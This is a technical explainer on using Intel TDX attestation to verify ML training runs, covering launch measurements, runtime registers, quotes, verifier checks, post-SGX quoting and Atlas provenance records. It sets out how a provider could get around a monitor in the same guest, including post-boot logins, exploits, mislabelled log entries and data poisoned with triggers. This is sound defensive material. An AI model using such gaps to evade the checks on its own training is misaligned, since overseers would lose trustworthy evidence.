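# Intel TDX Attestation for Machine Learning Training Systems and Their Monitors

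## Checking a training run on a machine you do not control

Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) is a feature of Intel's server processors that isolates a virtual machine from the computer hosting it. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and one physical server can run many. TDX also produces signed evidence of the software a virtual machine started with, which someone elsewhere can check. Intel built TDX for cloud customers with confidential data, but researchers have since used it to give outsiders evidence about how a company trained a machine learning model.

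Suppose a customer hires a provider to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Before the work starts, they agree on the dataset, the training code, and a configuration file that fixes the base model, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. The provider runs the job and hands over the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A verifier, who may be the customer, an auditor or a regulator, wants evidence that this dataset, this code and this configuration produced these weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) addresses a harder version of this problem, in which the client supplies the data and settings but never sees the weights.

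The provider has reasons to break the agreement. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, point out that a firm doing outsourced training can save money by shortening or skipping steps. It might make two passes over the data when the contract requires three. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, worry about trainers who slip test questions into the training data and so report an inflated score.

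*OVIG* (2026) reviews methods that look for traces of the training in a finished model's behaviour, such as watermarks, and finds that they do not on their own show that the provider followed the declared process. Repeating the whole run would be better evidence, but it would take about as much computation as the original. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, take even more. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, cite overheads of 518 to 4,200 times the training time for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use. The amount of computation these methods need is a large part of the case for using hardware.

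### Hashes, signatures and remote attestation

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing one byte gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string. The customer can therefore hash its own copy of the dataset and compare the result with the string the provider reports. A match shows only that the provider knows the right string, and the training code may never have read the file.

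A digital signature shows that the holder of a private key signed a message exactly as it appears, but it doesn't show that the message is true. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature.

A measurement is a hash that one component takes of another's code, data or configuration, usually before the other starts. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's attestation architecture, gives the example of a computer starting up. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, which then measures the operating system kernel. This only works if the bootloader cannot change its own recorded measurement.

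Remote attestation combines these pieces. For the fine-tuning job it would go roughly like this:

1. The verifier sends the provider's machine a fresh random number, so that the provider cannot pass off old evidence as new.
2. A protected component on that machine puts the number together with its measurements and signs the result, using a key that the provider cannot reach.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificates and checks that the random number is the one it sent.
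4. The verifier compares the measurements with its reference values, the hashes it expects to see if the approved software is running.

Successful attestation shows the verifier which software started on what hardware, but the verifier must still judge the quality of that software. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google staff working with Intel, states that Intel supplies the means to confirm that evidence comes from a genuine Intel platform, and that customers must check the contents against their own security policy. If the provider supplied the reference value and nobody else has read the code behind it, a match provides very little assurance.

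### Why the provider's own log is weak evidence

Many training teams already keep detailed records. Experiment trackers such as Weights & Biases store settings, metrics and model files for each run, though Spoczynski and colleagues note that these records typically carry no authentication. If the training software signed its own log, a reader could detect changes an outsider made in transit. The signature would not prevent the provider from falsifying the log, because the provider runs the software and holds the key. It could train on one dataset and sign a log that names another.

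Software distribution has the same difficulty, since users want to know which source code and build steps produced the program they install. SLSA's *Build*, part of a specification for software supply chains, grades the available evidence. Level 1 requires a record of the build, but forging it is trivial. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to generate and sign the record, so forging it takes a deliberate attack, though that attack may be easy. Level 3 also requires the platform to keep the signing secrets away from user-defined build steps. In a training run, the provider's training script corresponds to a user-defined build step. If the script signs its own log, the log does not meet even level 2, because no separate platform generated and signed it.

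Birkholz and colleagues state the general rule that the measuring component must be isolated enough from the component it measures to prevent that component from forging evidence about itself. They allow for many degrees of isolation, from ordinary process separation by an operating system to specialised chips. Process separation gives little protection against a provider who administers the operating system.

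Liu and Sharma show how much work it takes to do without such a barrier. They assume that the trainer controls the script, data pipeline, memory and storage, and may collude with the program that writes the record. Their system therefore chains together hashes of every training step and replays a random sample of the steps to check whether they reproduce the recorded results. This increased training time by at most 19% on a model of about 2 billion parameters. However, the fast version still depends on a protected program. The protection comes from software obfuscation instead of a chip, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can neither alter nor imitate the program.

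### Protecting a process or a whole virtual machine

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents other software on the machine cannot read or change. It can hold the measuring component, and the processor maker can vouch for the key that signs the results. Intel offers two kinds, which differ in how much software they isolate.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects part of a single program, in an area called an enclave. Developers who use SGX directly have to divide their application into trusted and untrusted parts, as Cybernetica's *Machine Learning on Confidential VMs* (2025) explains. Developers can avoid most of this rewriting by using a library operating system such as Gramine, a thin layer under the application that handles its requests to the real operating system.

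TDX protects an entire virtual machine, which Intel (2025) calls a trust domain, or TD. The virtual machine is the guest of a host, which consists of the physical machine and its hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. The processor encrypts each trust domain's memory with a separate key. An Intel-signed program called the TDX module creates and manages trust domains and keeps the hypervisor out of them. It also stores the measurements in registers, whose values go into a signed statement called the quote.

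Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran the same Llama2 language models under both SGX and TDX. With SGX, they found that Gramine supported some system calls only partly, which could slow complex workloads considerably. Under TDX they used standard Ubuntu Linux and DeepSpeed, a framework for spreading AI workloads over several processors, and judged TDX considerably easier to work with. Speed was a minor consideration. On a single processor socket, SGX slowed the models by about 5 to 6 percent compared with an unprotected machine, and TDX by about 5.5 to 11 percent. These figures come from running finished models, so they are only a rough guide to training.

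Training software strengthens the case for the virtual machine. A fine-tuning job needs Python, a framework such as PyTorch, device drivers and many other packages, and few providers would rewrite all of that to suit an enclave. Training data can also be too large to load into protected memory in the usual way. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Pile, a public text dataset of more than 800 gigabytes. Its system uses TDX partly because a confidential virtual machine can run an unmodified, full-featured operating system.

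Chrapek and colleagues point out that a drawback of this convenience is a larger trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. It now includes the guest's whole operating system and its services. In the fine-tuning job, the Linux kernel, PyTorch, the training script and whatever program records the training all run inside the same protected guest.

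### Who controls the host and who controls the guest

Intel designed TDX to protect a guest whose owner distrusts the host. Kleen and Reshetova's *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification* gives the main goal as removing the guest's need to trust the host and its hypervisor. It treats the software inside the guest as trusted and leaves the guest's ordinary programs out of its threat model. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023), an outside analysis from IBM, describes the same arrangement, in which the tenant owns what runs in the trust domain and that software is part of the trusted computing base. Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* identifies the change for Linux developers as the addition of one more attacker, a misbehaving host.

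A verifier checking a training run distrusts the provider, which may have written the training script, built the guest and kept the administrator's password. The verifier may ask for a monitor, which is software that records or checks what the training system does and reports back. If the monitor runs in the same trust domain as the training script, the basic TDX design does not isolate them from each other. Chantasantitam and colleagues start from this problem in their November 2026 work on run-time evidence. An attacker who gets code running inside the virtual machine can change any code or data there that has no further protection, including the component that takes the measurements.

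How much this matters depends on what the provider controls.

If the provider controls only the host, the customer builds the guest, including the training script and the monitor. Intel designed TDX for this situation. If the provider swaps the kernel or edits its start-up options, the measurements no longer match. Once the guest is running, the host cannot read or rewrite its private memory. The host still supplies the guest's devices and disks, so the guest has to hash the dataset as it reads it, and its kernel has to withstand hostile input. In Linux 5.15, Kleen and Reshetova counted 5,198 places in driver start-up code alone that could take in malicious values from the host. The host can also shut the job down at any time, which TDX is not designed to prevent.

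Suppose the provider controls only the guest's code, running its own training software on machines rented from a cloud company. TDX then shields the provider's work and the customer's data from the cloud company, but this does not help the verifier check the training run. Attestation helps with that to the extent that the measurements identify software the verifier has read. If the guest accepts logins or fetches more code after it starts, the provider can run any software alongside the monitor. The cloud company may also keep some control. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025) found that all the major cloud companies keep control over critical parts of the trusted software stack, and that some intervene in the attestation process. This is a defect for a tenant with secrets, but a verifier who suspects the tenant might tolerate it if the cloud company is independent of the tenant.

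A large AI developer that trains on its own servers controls both the host and the guest. It writes the training script, builds the guest, runs the hypervisor and can open the case. Host and guest can then cooperate. TDX lets a trust domain share memory with the host, because ordinary input and output depend on it, so code in the guest can send data out or take instructions in without breaking any rule that TDX enforces. The developer supplies or configures every part of the system except Intel's chip and Intel's software, and it has physical access to the chip.

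A contract can move a job from one of these cases to another. If the provider agrees to run a fixed guest that the verifier has inspected, with no logins and no means of loading further code, the provider gives up most of its control over the guest. It then has to show its training code to the verifier or to someone both sides trust, and the reviewer must also check a Linux system and a machine learning framework. Even a careful review would miss some vulnerabilities. Chantasantitam and colleagues note that run-time vulnerabilities are still regularly found in PyTorch and TensorFlow, and a provider who chooses some of the guest's inputs could try to exploit one.

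Researchers disagree about what to build on TDX attestation. Spoczynski and colleagues would attest the whole pipeline, with an authenticated record of every transformation from the raw data to the delivered model. *PAL*M*, by Chantasantitam and colleagues, attests each operation by hashing its inputs and outputs inside the trust domain and binding the hashes into the signed evidence. Other designs isolate the monitor within the guest so that the training code cannot rewrite it. Sceptics would not rely on evidence from hardware the provider holds because, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), the physical security of current devices does not address untrusted operators.

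## How Intel TDX measures a virtual machine and signs the result

Each of these designs relies on the quote. Suppose the provider in the fine-tuning job has agreed to run a guest that the customer inspected beforehand. The TDX module, the guest's firmware and kernel, the processor and a separate signing program all help produce the quote for that guest, and a fault in any of them could make the quote misleading.

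The host first loads the TDX module using an Intel-signed loader. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, the module runs from an isolated range of memory in its own processor mode, Secure Arbitration Mode. Intel explains in its white paper on TDX that the loader also records the module's hash and security version number in hardware registers. Intel raises the security version number when it fixes vulnerabilities, so a verifier can later tell whether the host loaded an old module.

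Intel publishes the module's source code, but Cheng and colleagues point out that tenants must still trust that the program Intel signed matches the code they reviewed. Outsiders can check this if they can rebuild a component and get an identical file. Intel provides instructions for doing this with the loader.

### Building the guest and computing the MRTD

The hypervisor cannot write to a trust domain's private memory, so it builds the guest by sending requests to the module. Intel (2026), in the November edition of the *TDX Module Base Architecture Specification*, separates the functions that the host calls from those that the guest calls, and treats the build as a stage that comes before the guest runs. The build goes roughly like this:

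1. The hypervisor asks for a new trust domain, and the processor generates a memory encryption key for it.
2. The hypervisor supplies settings, such as the number of virtual processors and whether debugging is on.
3. The hypervisor hands over the guest's starting contents in pages of 4,096 bytes. The module copies each page into encrypted memory and adds the page's address to a running hash.
4. The hypervisor asks the module to add the page's contents to the same hash, 256 bytes at a time.
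5. The hypervisor tells the module that the build is finished. The module completes the hash and stores it as the MRTD, the launch measurement. The guest can now start, and neither it nor the host can change the MRTD.

The hash function is SHA-384, which always outputs 48 bytes. The final MRTD changes if the hypervisor alters one byte of a measured page, puts the page at another address, or makes the requests in a different order.

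Steps 3 and 4 are separate requests, so the hypervisor can add a page, such as blank working memory, without measuring its contents. A dishonest host can't use this to replace code that the approved build measures, because leaving out a step 4 request also changes the MRTD. Whoever calculates the reference value has to know which pages the hypervisor should measure, and the approved firmware must not run anything in the unmeasured pages without checking it first.

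The starting contents are usually just the virtual firmware, a small program that finds and starts an operating system. The MRTD therefore doesn't cover the Linux kernel, PyTorch or the training script. Two customers who use the same firmware build with the same layout will get the same MRTD, even if one is training a language model and the other is running a payroll database.

The MRTD doesn't cover memory that the guest gains later either. Intel's specification allows the guest to convert shared memory to private while it runs. The module clears each such page before the guest can use it as private memory, so the host cannot use the conversion to plant code.

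### Extending the RTMRs as the guest boots

To record what the firmware loads next, TDX provides four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. Each holds 48 bytes and starts at zero. The guest cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only ask the module to extend the register with a digest, which is the hash of whatever the guest is recording:

new = SHA-384(old || digest)

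The symbol || means joining two values end to end. The module appends the 48-byte digest to the 48 bytes already in the register, hashes all 96 bytes and replaces the old value with the result. One register can therefore summarise any number of events. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most PCs, updates its registers in the same way, so bootloaders already contain much of the code needed to take the measurements.

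During boot, each program measures the next one before handing over control. In Intel's firmware design, RTMR0 covers the firmware's configuration and the host-supplied description of the virtual hardware. RTMR1 covers the bootloader and kernel, and RTMR2 covers the kernel's start-up options and the small file system it uses while starting. RTMR3 is free for other software. Some boot methods divide these items differently, so the verifier needs to know which method the guest uses.

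A toy rule in place of SHA-384 shows how extension behaves. The rule multiplies the old value by 37, adds the digest, and keeps the last three digits. Suppose a register starts at 0 and records the bootloader, the kernel, and the start-up options, in that order, with invented digests of 412, 185, and 730. The first step gives 37 × 0 + 412 = 412. The second gives 37 × 412 + 185 = 15,429, which shortens to 429. The third gives 37 × 429 + 730 = 16,603, which shortens to 603.

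| Boot sequence | Digests, in order | Register after each step |
|---|---|---|
| As approved | 412, 185, 730 | 412, 429, **603** |
| Altered kernel | 412, 186, 730 | 412, 430, **640** |
| Kernel and options swapped | 412, 730, 185 | 412, 974, **223** |
| Kernel not recorded | 412, 730 | 412, 974 |

Each result feeds into the next, so the altered kernel changes the final value even though the later step is the same. Swapping two steps changes it for the same reason.

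Under the toy rule, an attacker who loaded the altered kernel could extend the register with 693 instead of 730 and get 603, the approved value. SHA-384 is designed to prevent this, and nobody knows a practical way to find a digest that would produce a chosen register value. The attacker also cannot reset the register to zero, because the registers reset only when the host builds a new trust domain.

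However, the guest's own software supplies the digests, and the module extends the register with whatever it receives. Malicious firmware could load the altered kernel and still record 185, leaving the register at 603. An RTMR value therefore provides little assurance without a matching MRTD, which identifies the firmware that took the first measurements. If the verifier has reviewed that firmware and knows that it measures the bootloader correctly, the bootloader's digest is credible. If the verifier has also reviewed the bootloader, the kernel's digest is credible as well.

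### Requesting a report

When the guest needs evidence for an outside party, its kernel requests a report from the module. The report contains the MRTD, the four RTMRs, the guest's settings, and the module's identity and version. It also contains REPORTDATA, 64 bytes that the guest supplies with the request and the module copies without interpreting them.

REPORTDATA lets the guest tie the measurements to something that happened after boot. In the fine-tuning job, the customer might send a 32-byte random number as a challenge. The monitor could put that number in the first half of the field and a 32-byte hash of the training record in the second half. If the guest has more to include, it can hash all the items together and put that hash in the field, as long as the verifier also receives the items and can recompute the hash.

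Many systems also put a hash of a public key in REPORTDATA. The guest generates the key pair after it starts and keeps the private key in its protected memory. The verifier can then open an encrypted connection to the holder of that private key, or accept records signed with it, without asking for a new quote every time. This assumes that the approved software never lets the private key leave the guest.

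The field shows only that something in the guest chose those 64 bytes. A training record with that hash could still be inaccurate. The report also doesn't identify which program in the guest requested it, so when a monitor shares the guest with the provider's code, a verifier can't tell from the report which of them made the request.

The processor then adds a message authentication code to the report, a short value calculated from the report's contents and a secret key. The code no longer matches if anyone changes the contents. Unlike a digital signature, it is created and checked with the same key, so anyone with the key to check a code could also forge one. The key stays inside the processor, and software can only ask the processor to check a report, so only the machine that produced a report can check it.

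### Turning the report into a quote

For a remote customer to verify the report, the provider's machine has to check it and sign it with a private key that has a matching public key. On current processors, the quoting enclave, a small Intel-signed program running under SGX, does this. TDX therefore depends on SGX for remote attestation even though the training job never uses SGX, so Cheng and colleagues count SGX and Intel's attestation enclaves as part of the TDX trusted computing base.

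The enclave runs outside the trust domain, so the guest sends its report to the hypervisor, which passes it to the enclave through a service on the host. The provider may control every step of that route and can refuse to deliver the report. If it edits the report, the authentication code no longer matches. The enclave has the processor check the code and, if it is correct, signs the contents with a private attestation key. The signed result is the quote, which the host can send over any network because anyone with the public key can check it.

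The customer now has to establish that the attestation key belongs to a genuine quoting enclave and not to a program that the provider wrote. The evidence for this is a chain with the following links:

- The quoting enclave derives its attestation key from a secret that is specific to the processor and to Intel's enclaves.
- Another Intel enclave on the same machine signs a statement that this attestation key belongs to the quoting enclave. It signs with the provisioning certification key, which the processor derives from its own secrets and its patch level.
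- Intel issues a platform certificate for the public half of the provisioning certification key.
- An Intel certificate authority signs the platform certificate, and Intel's root certificate vouches for that authority. The verifier keeps its own copy of the root.

The provisioning certification key depends on the patch level, so a machine running old microcode (the updatable code inside the processor) cannot produce the key for a newer version. It therefore cannot use the certificate that Intel issued for that version.

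Servers with several processors must be registered before Intel can issue a certificate. The processors in such a server share a set of platform root keys, and Intel's *Services to Meet Today’s Heightened Security Demands* describes the registration service. A second Intel service supplies the platform certificates. According to Cheng and colleagues, it also supplies lists of revoked certificates and information about which versions of the trusted components are current, so tenants have to trust Intel to run this service properly as well as to make the chip.

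The chain also depends on the chip's keys staying secret. Someone who extracted an attestation key could sign any measurements, and the quote would pass the signature checks.

### What the verifier checks

When the quote arrives, the customer has six things to check:

1. The signatures are valid all the way from the quote to Intel's root certificate, the signer is a quoting enclave that Intel recognises, and Intel hasn't revoked any certificate in the chain.
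2. The processor's microcode, the TDX module and the quoting enclave have the security updates that the verifier requires.
3. The debug flag is off.
4. The MRTD equals the reference value for the approved firmware.
5. The event log reproduces the RTMRs, and each entry in it is acceptable.
6. REPORTDATA contains the verifier's own challenge, together with the expected hash or key.

Software libraries can do most of the first check automatically. The debug check examines a single bit, but skipping it would be a serious mistake because in debug mode the host can read the guest's processor state and private memory. IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft format for attestation results, has separate fields for the debug flag, the module's security version, and the processor features available to the guest.

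Checking patch status takes more judgement. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists the processor models each security issue affects, and Intel's certificate service publishes signed data that a verifier can compare with the version numbers in the quote. The comparison can show that the machine is up to date, out of date, or in need of a configuration change. Intel lets the verifier decide which of these results to accept.

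A machine can be reported as "up to date" even though it lacks the latest security updates. Fortanix, which sells confidential computing software, noted that Intel gave operators 12 months to install the updates it announced on 12 November 2024. During that time, a provider could leave its machines unpatched and the workload's owner could not tell. Fortanix says it raised the problem with Intel in September 2024, and that Intel later began numbering each release of its patch data so that verifiers could distinguish them. A verifier who suspects the provider should require recent data, because the flaws an update fixes are already public and the provider may have a reason to exploit them.

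The module's version can also change during a job, because Intel's specification allows the module to be updated on a running system. Version 5 of the quote format has a second set of version numbers for that case. For a fine-tuning job that lasts several weeks, the customer might want to know which module was running at the start and which was running when the quote was made.

The event log lists the digests that the guest recorded, with a description of each. The RTMRs are only summaries, so the verifier needs the log to find out what went into them. To check the log against an RTMR, the verifier replays it, starting from zero and applying the extension rule to each digest in turn. In the toy example, a log with the digests 412, 185 and 730 replays to 603. If the provider loaded the altered kernel and edited the log to show 185, the replay would still give 603, but the register in the quote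 would contain 640.

This is why the provider can store and send the log without any protection. The replay detects changes to the digests but may not detect changes to the descriptions. For example, an entry might pair the description "approved kernel" with the digest of a different kernel, and the replay would still succeed. The verifier should therefore look up each digest in its own list of approved components and ignore any description it cannot confirm.

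The challenge in REPORTDATA shows that the guest requested the report after the verifier sent the challenge, but not when the guest booted. If the provider restarts the guest halfway through the job with the same software, the measurements before and after the restart will be identical. The customer can detect the restart if the approved software generates a new key at each boot and includes it in every report. Quotes from the start and end of the job should then contain the same key if the guest has not restarted.

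### What a correct quote proves

If all six checks pass and the hardware's keys are still secret, the customer knows that a genuine Intel processor at an acceptable patch level ran a trust domain whose measured starting contents match the approved firmware. The customer also knows that software in the guest recorded a particular sequence of digests and that the guest included the customer's challenge in its report. If the firmware, bootloader and kernel record accurate measurements, the customer also knows which kernel started and with which options.

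The customer still has to judge the software itself, because the approved monitor's measurement will match the reference value even if the monitor counts the passes over the dataset incorrectly.

A correct quote also gives little evidence of what happened after boot. Suppose the approved guest allows logins and nothing in it records the commands people run. The provider could boot it, wait for the customer to check a quote, then log in and change the number of passes from three to two. A second quote would be genuine and contain the same MRTD and RTMR values, because the guest never recorded the change.

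The provider may not need a login to change what the approved program does. Cheng and colleagues explain that TDX prevents the host from tampering with a guest's instructions but does not further guarantee control-flow integrity (that a program follows only the paths its developers intended). They consider that protection the responsibility of the guest's owner. An exploit against PyTorch could therefore change the program's behavior without changing any measurement.

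Neither the MRTD nor a normal boot log covers dataset files that the training script opens after boot, so software inside the guest has to hash the data and record the hash in an RTMR or in REPORTDATA.

### Measuring files at run time

The measurements can cover more of the guest if its contents are fixed before it boots. The provider and customer can agree on a read-only disk image containing Linux, PyTorch, the monitor and the training script. The kernel checks each disk block it reads against a tree of hashes, and the hash at the top of the tree determines the contents of the whole image. If that hash is part of the kernel's start-up options, the boot measurements cover it, so the provider cannot alter a file in the image without either changing an RTMR or causing the kernel to reject the altered block.

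This works well for software that stays the same for the whole job. Anything on a writable disk or from the network is outside the image, and the provider may need to supply some of its files after boot.

The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can measure these files when programs open them. Before a program runs or reads a file that IMA's policy covers, IMA hashes the file, adds the digest to a log and extends a register. IMA's developers designed it around a TPM, so in a trust domain it needs either kernel support for sending its digests to an RTMR or a software TPM that the quote covers in some way.

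The kernel extends the register before the file runs, so if the provider copies a malicious program into the guest and starts it, the program's digest is in the register before its first instruction runs. Even if the program takes over the kernel, it cannot remove that entry. It can stop the kernel from recording anything afterward, but a later quote will still show that an unapproved program ran.

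Unlike boot measurements alone, this would catch a provider who logs in and starts a new program, but it might not catch one who edits the training script. A policy that covers only executable programs records the Python interpreter but not the script, because the interpreter opens the script as an ordinary file. To detect the edit, the policy must also cover files that programs read, and a Python job with a large framework can read thousands of them.

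The verifier cannot use a single reference value for a register that records that many entries. The order in which a busy system opens files varies from one boot to the next, and the extension rule depends on order, so two untampered runs of the same job can end with different values in the same register. The verifier has to obtain the log, replay it, and compare every digest with a list of approved files. One routine software update could add hundreds of digests to that list.

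IMA is also slow for large datasets because it normally has to read and hash a whole file before a program can open it. The guest would read a dataset of hundreds of gigabytes once to measure it and again to train on it. A training system can save time by having its data loader hash each piece of the dataset as it is used. The customer must then trust the loader as well as the kernel, and the loader runs among the provider's other training software.

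Run-time measurement still leaves out anything that doesn't pass through a file the policy covers. For example, a program can receive code over the network and run it directly from memory. An exploit can redirect a program that IMA has already measured, and a user can type commands into a Python session. For the files it does record, IMA shows only that a program had access to particular contents. If the log includes the digest of the agreed dataset, the training script may still have read the dataset once and trained on something else.

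A guest that allows no logins and strictly limits which files can run would close some of these gaps. The measurements would show that these restrictions were in place at boot, and the reviewed kernel would enforce them afterwards.

### What will sign quotes after SGX

The quoting enclave needs SGX, which Intel plans to drop from its server processors after Diamond Rapids, the upcoming generation of Xeon chips. Intel announced this on 9 October 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*). It will support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s, and has prepared guidance for developers on moving to TDX and confidential containers (Antipov 2026, *Конец эпохи SGX*, "The end of the SGX era").

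Moving an application to TDX doesn't solve the problem of who signs the quotes. Intel's documents indicate that the TDX module itself will take over signing them. They include a draft specification, *Intel TDX Module Extension for Quoting*, dated February 2026 and released for community review.

An Intel engineer has posted code to support this in Linux. In *Enable DICE-based TDX Quoting Extension*, Xu (2026) explains that the host currently needs a separate software service to generate quotes, but the extension lets the TDX module generate them directly. The change "replaces SGX-based attestation" and moves away from formats that only Intel uses. Xu doesn't tie it to Diamond Rapids or name the first processor that will depend on it. But a Xeon without SGX can't run the present quoting enclave, so the module will very likely sign the quotes on later generations.

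The new quotes use the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE). *Enable TDX Module Extensions and DICE-based TDX Quoting* (Xu, 2026), the earlier version of the same patches, describes DICE as an industry-standard framework that layers evidence through a chain of certificates. In the general DICE design, a device starts with a secret in hardware. Each layer of firmware measures the next layer and combines that measurement with its own secret to derive the next layer's secret. The next layer's key comes from that secret, and a certificate links the key to the measurement. If the firmware changes, its key changes, so it cannot use the old version's certificate.

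Steps 3 to 6 of the verifier's checklist should stay much the same, since the module will still report the MRTD, the RTMRs and REPORTDATA. The signature check will need new software. At present the host must contact an Intel service for a certificate before it can produce usable quotes, but Xu writes that the new quotes will contain all of the attestation evidence. That would make it easier to attest machines with no internet connection. The verifier would still need recent information from Intel about vulnerabilities, because a quote cannot list flaws discovered after it was signed.

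Removing SGX takes several enclaves out of the trusted computing base but requires the module to do more. The quoting enclave already accepts whatever the module puts in a report, so a compromised module can get false measurements signed under either design. If the module also handles the signing key, a bug that leaks its memory might expose the key, and an attacker could then sign false quotes on another computer. The risk depends on how the module stores the key and how easily Intel can replace it.

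The request will still go through the host. In the Linux patches, the guest requests a quote from the hypervisor, which calls the TDX module instead of passing the request to a service. In a reply on the kernel mailing list on 2 July, Borisov (2026) objected to the name "in-kernel" quote generation, arguing that the real difference is whether the TDX module produces the quote. The patches were still under review then.

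Xu also mentions that an update to a running module must not raise the maximum size of a quote, or attestation could fail, because Linux sets aside memory for the quote when it starts TDX. This limit may soon matter, since Intel is adding post-quantum cryptography to TDX, according to Antipov, and post-quantum signatures tend to be much longer than today's. If the original buffer is too small for them, operators would have to restart the host to switch.

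Verifiers who keep training records for years should store the certificates, revocation lists and patch data with the quote and the event log, so they can check the whole set later without Intel's services. Someone may dispute in 2033 how a company trained a model in 2026, and by then Intel may no longer support the platform that signed the quote.

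## The case for attesting the whole training pipeline

A quote covers one trust domain on one machine, but the fine-tuning job depends on work that other people did elsewhere. Someone trained the base model and uploaded it to a model hub, a site that stores and distributes models, and a contractor may have cleaned the customer's dataset. If the contractor added poisoned examples, which teach a model to misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger, a valid quote from the provider's machine would only help confirm that the provider trained on the poisoned file.

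Atlas, which Intel Labs published in 2025, is a framework for recording the whole training pipeline. Spoczynski and colleagues want every transformation of a dataset or model to leave a signed record, tied to hardware evidence of where the work ran. Each record identifies the records for its inputs, so a verifier can start with the delivered weights and work backwards through the fine-tuning, the base model and the data cleaning, even when different companies did each step.

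A signature on the finished model gives much less information than attestation of the whole pipeline. Google (2025) recommends signing models through Sigstore, an open-source signing service, so that users can tell who released a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The signature doesn't show how the signer made the model, and nobody can reliably work that out from the weights.

Pipeline records would also help when someone discovers a problem years later. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) cites LAION-5B, a public dataset in which Stanford investigators found many images of child sexual abuse. With complete records, an auditor could list the models trained on that dataset without relying on what each developer chose to write down. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of published work, finds a shift from logs that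 people can edit to records that others can check cryptographically.

### Trusted and untrusted parties

Atlas divides the people and organisations around a model into six roles, and its threat model trusts three of them.

| Role | In the fine-tuning job | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact producer | Whoever made the base model or the dataset | No |
| Machine-learning service provider | The provider running the job | No |
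| Model hub | The site that supplied the base model | No |
| Transparency service | Whoever runs the log of records | Yes |
| Verifier | The customer, an auditor or a regulator | Yes |
| Model user | Whoever runs the finished model | Yes |

The untrusted parties may work together. A hub could attach a different model's signature, and a colluding provider could accept the model anyway. A producer could leave an ingredient off its list to get around a regulation. In each case the attacker wants the transparency service to sign a tampered file or a false record.

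This makes the transparency service attractive to control. The service has to check incoming evidence correctly and keep accurate reference values, which Spoczynski and colleagues call golden values. They expect both model vendors and independent parties to run these services. A vendor that runs the service for a model it trained would hold both a trusted role and an untrusted one, so a verifier who suspects the vendor should want someone else to run it.

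The threat model also assumes that the hardware and cryptography work correctly and have no known vulnerabilities, and that the participating organisations protect their keys and networks. It excludes side-channel attacks (which infer secrets from clues such as timing), physical attacks on the hardware, attempts to take the network offline, and attacks by people querying the finished model. These assumptions are fairly ordinary for a cloud customer worried about a dishonest employee, but they are much harder to accept when the suspected attacker owns the servers and can open them.

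### Following the fine-tuning job through Atlas

The provider installs an attestation client, the program that takes measurements and writes records. The job then goes roughly like this:

1. The client hashes the dataset, the base model, the training script and the configuration file. It asks a verification service to compare the hashes with reference values and to check any earlier records for these files.
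2. The client checks the hardware evidence for the machine and its software before training begins.
3. The job runs inside a trust domain. The client follows it and records changes to the weights, the configuration and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate.
4. When training ends, the client hashes the new weights. It puts the input and output hashes into a record with the details of the run, and signs the record with a key generated inside the TEE.
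5. Before signing, the client also adds the hashes of the earlier records for the dataset and the base model. These links form what Spoczynski and colleagues call a provenance chain.
6. The client sends the signed record to the transparency service, which adds it to an append-only log.

Suppose the contractor's record lists every step it took to clean the dataset, and months later the contractor edits the record to hide one. The edited record's hash no longer matches the hash inside the fine-tuning record. To hide the mismatch, the contractor would need a new fine-tuning record signed by the client, and new versions of any later records that link back to it.

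The customer first confirms that the expected parties signed the records and that the files match their reference values. It then checks the hardware evidence for each step, and finally follows the chain back as far as its policy requires. A company buying a chatbot might stop at a base model from a developer it trusts, while a regulator might want to go back to the raw data.

The new weights can't have a reference value, because nobody knows their hash until training has finished. The customer has to judge them by the inputs, the software and the evidence about the run. If the provider changes the configuration from three passes to two, or rewrites the script to ignore that setting, the changed file's hash won't match its reference value. But the provider might also stop the approved script early, or replace the weights just before the client hashes them. Whether Atlas detects either depends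 on how well the client is protected from other code in the same guest.

The chain also begins only when Atlas first hashes the data. If a producer merges data from several sources before then, they can leave one off the list of sources, and nothing later in the chain will reveal the omission.

### How the log exposes later changes

The log is a Merkle tree, which summarises any number of records in one hash, called the root. For a log with four records, A, B, C and D, the operator hashes each record, then joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result. The operator does the same for C and D, then joins the two results and hashes them to get the root, which changes if any record changes.

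To prove that C is in the log, the operator sends the customer the hash of D and the combined hash for A and B. The customer hashes its own copy of C, recalculates the root and compares it with the published one. These proofs stay short as the log grows, needing at most seven hashes for 100 records and at most 20 for a million. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in last month's, so a customer who kept the old root can tell whether the operator has since removed or altered any of those records.

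Atlas can use a separate tree for each pipeline and include the root of one tree in the next. A verifier then has less to search when it follows a model through several rounds of training.

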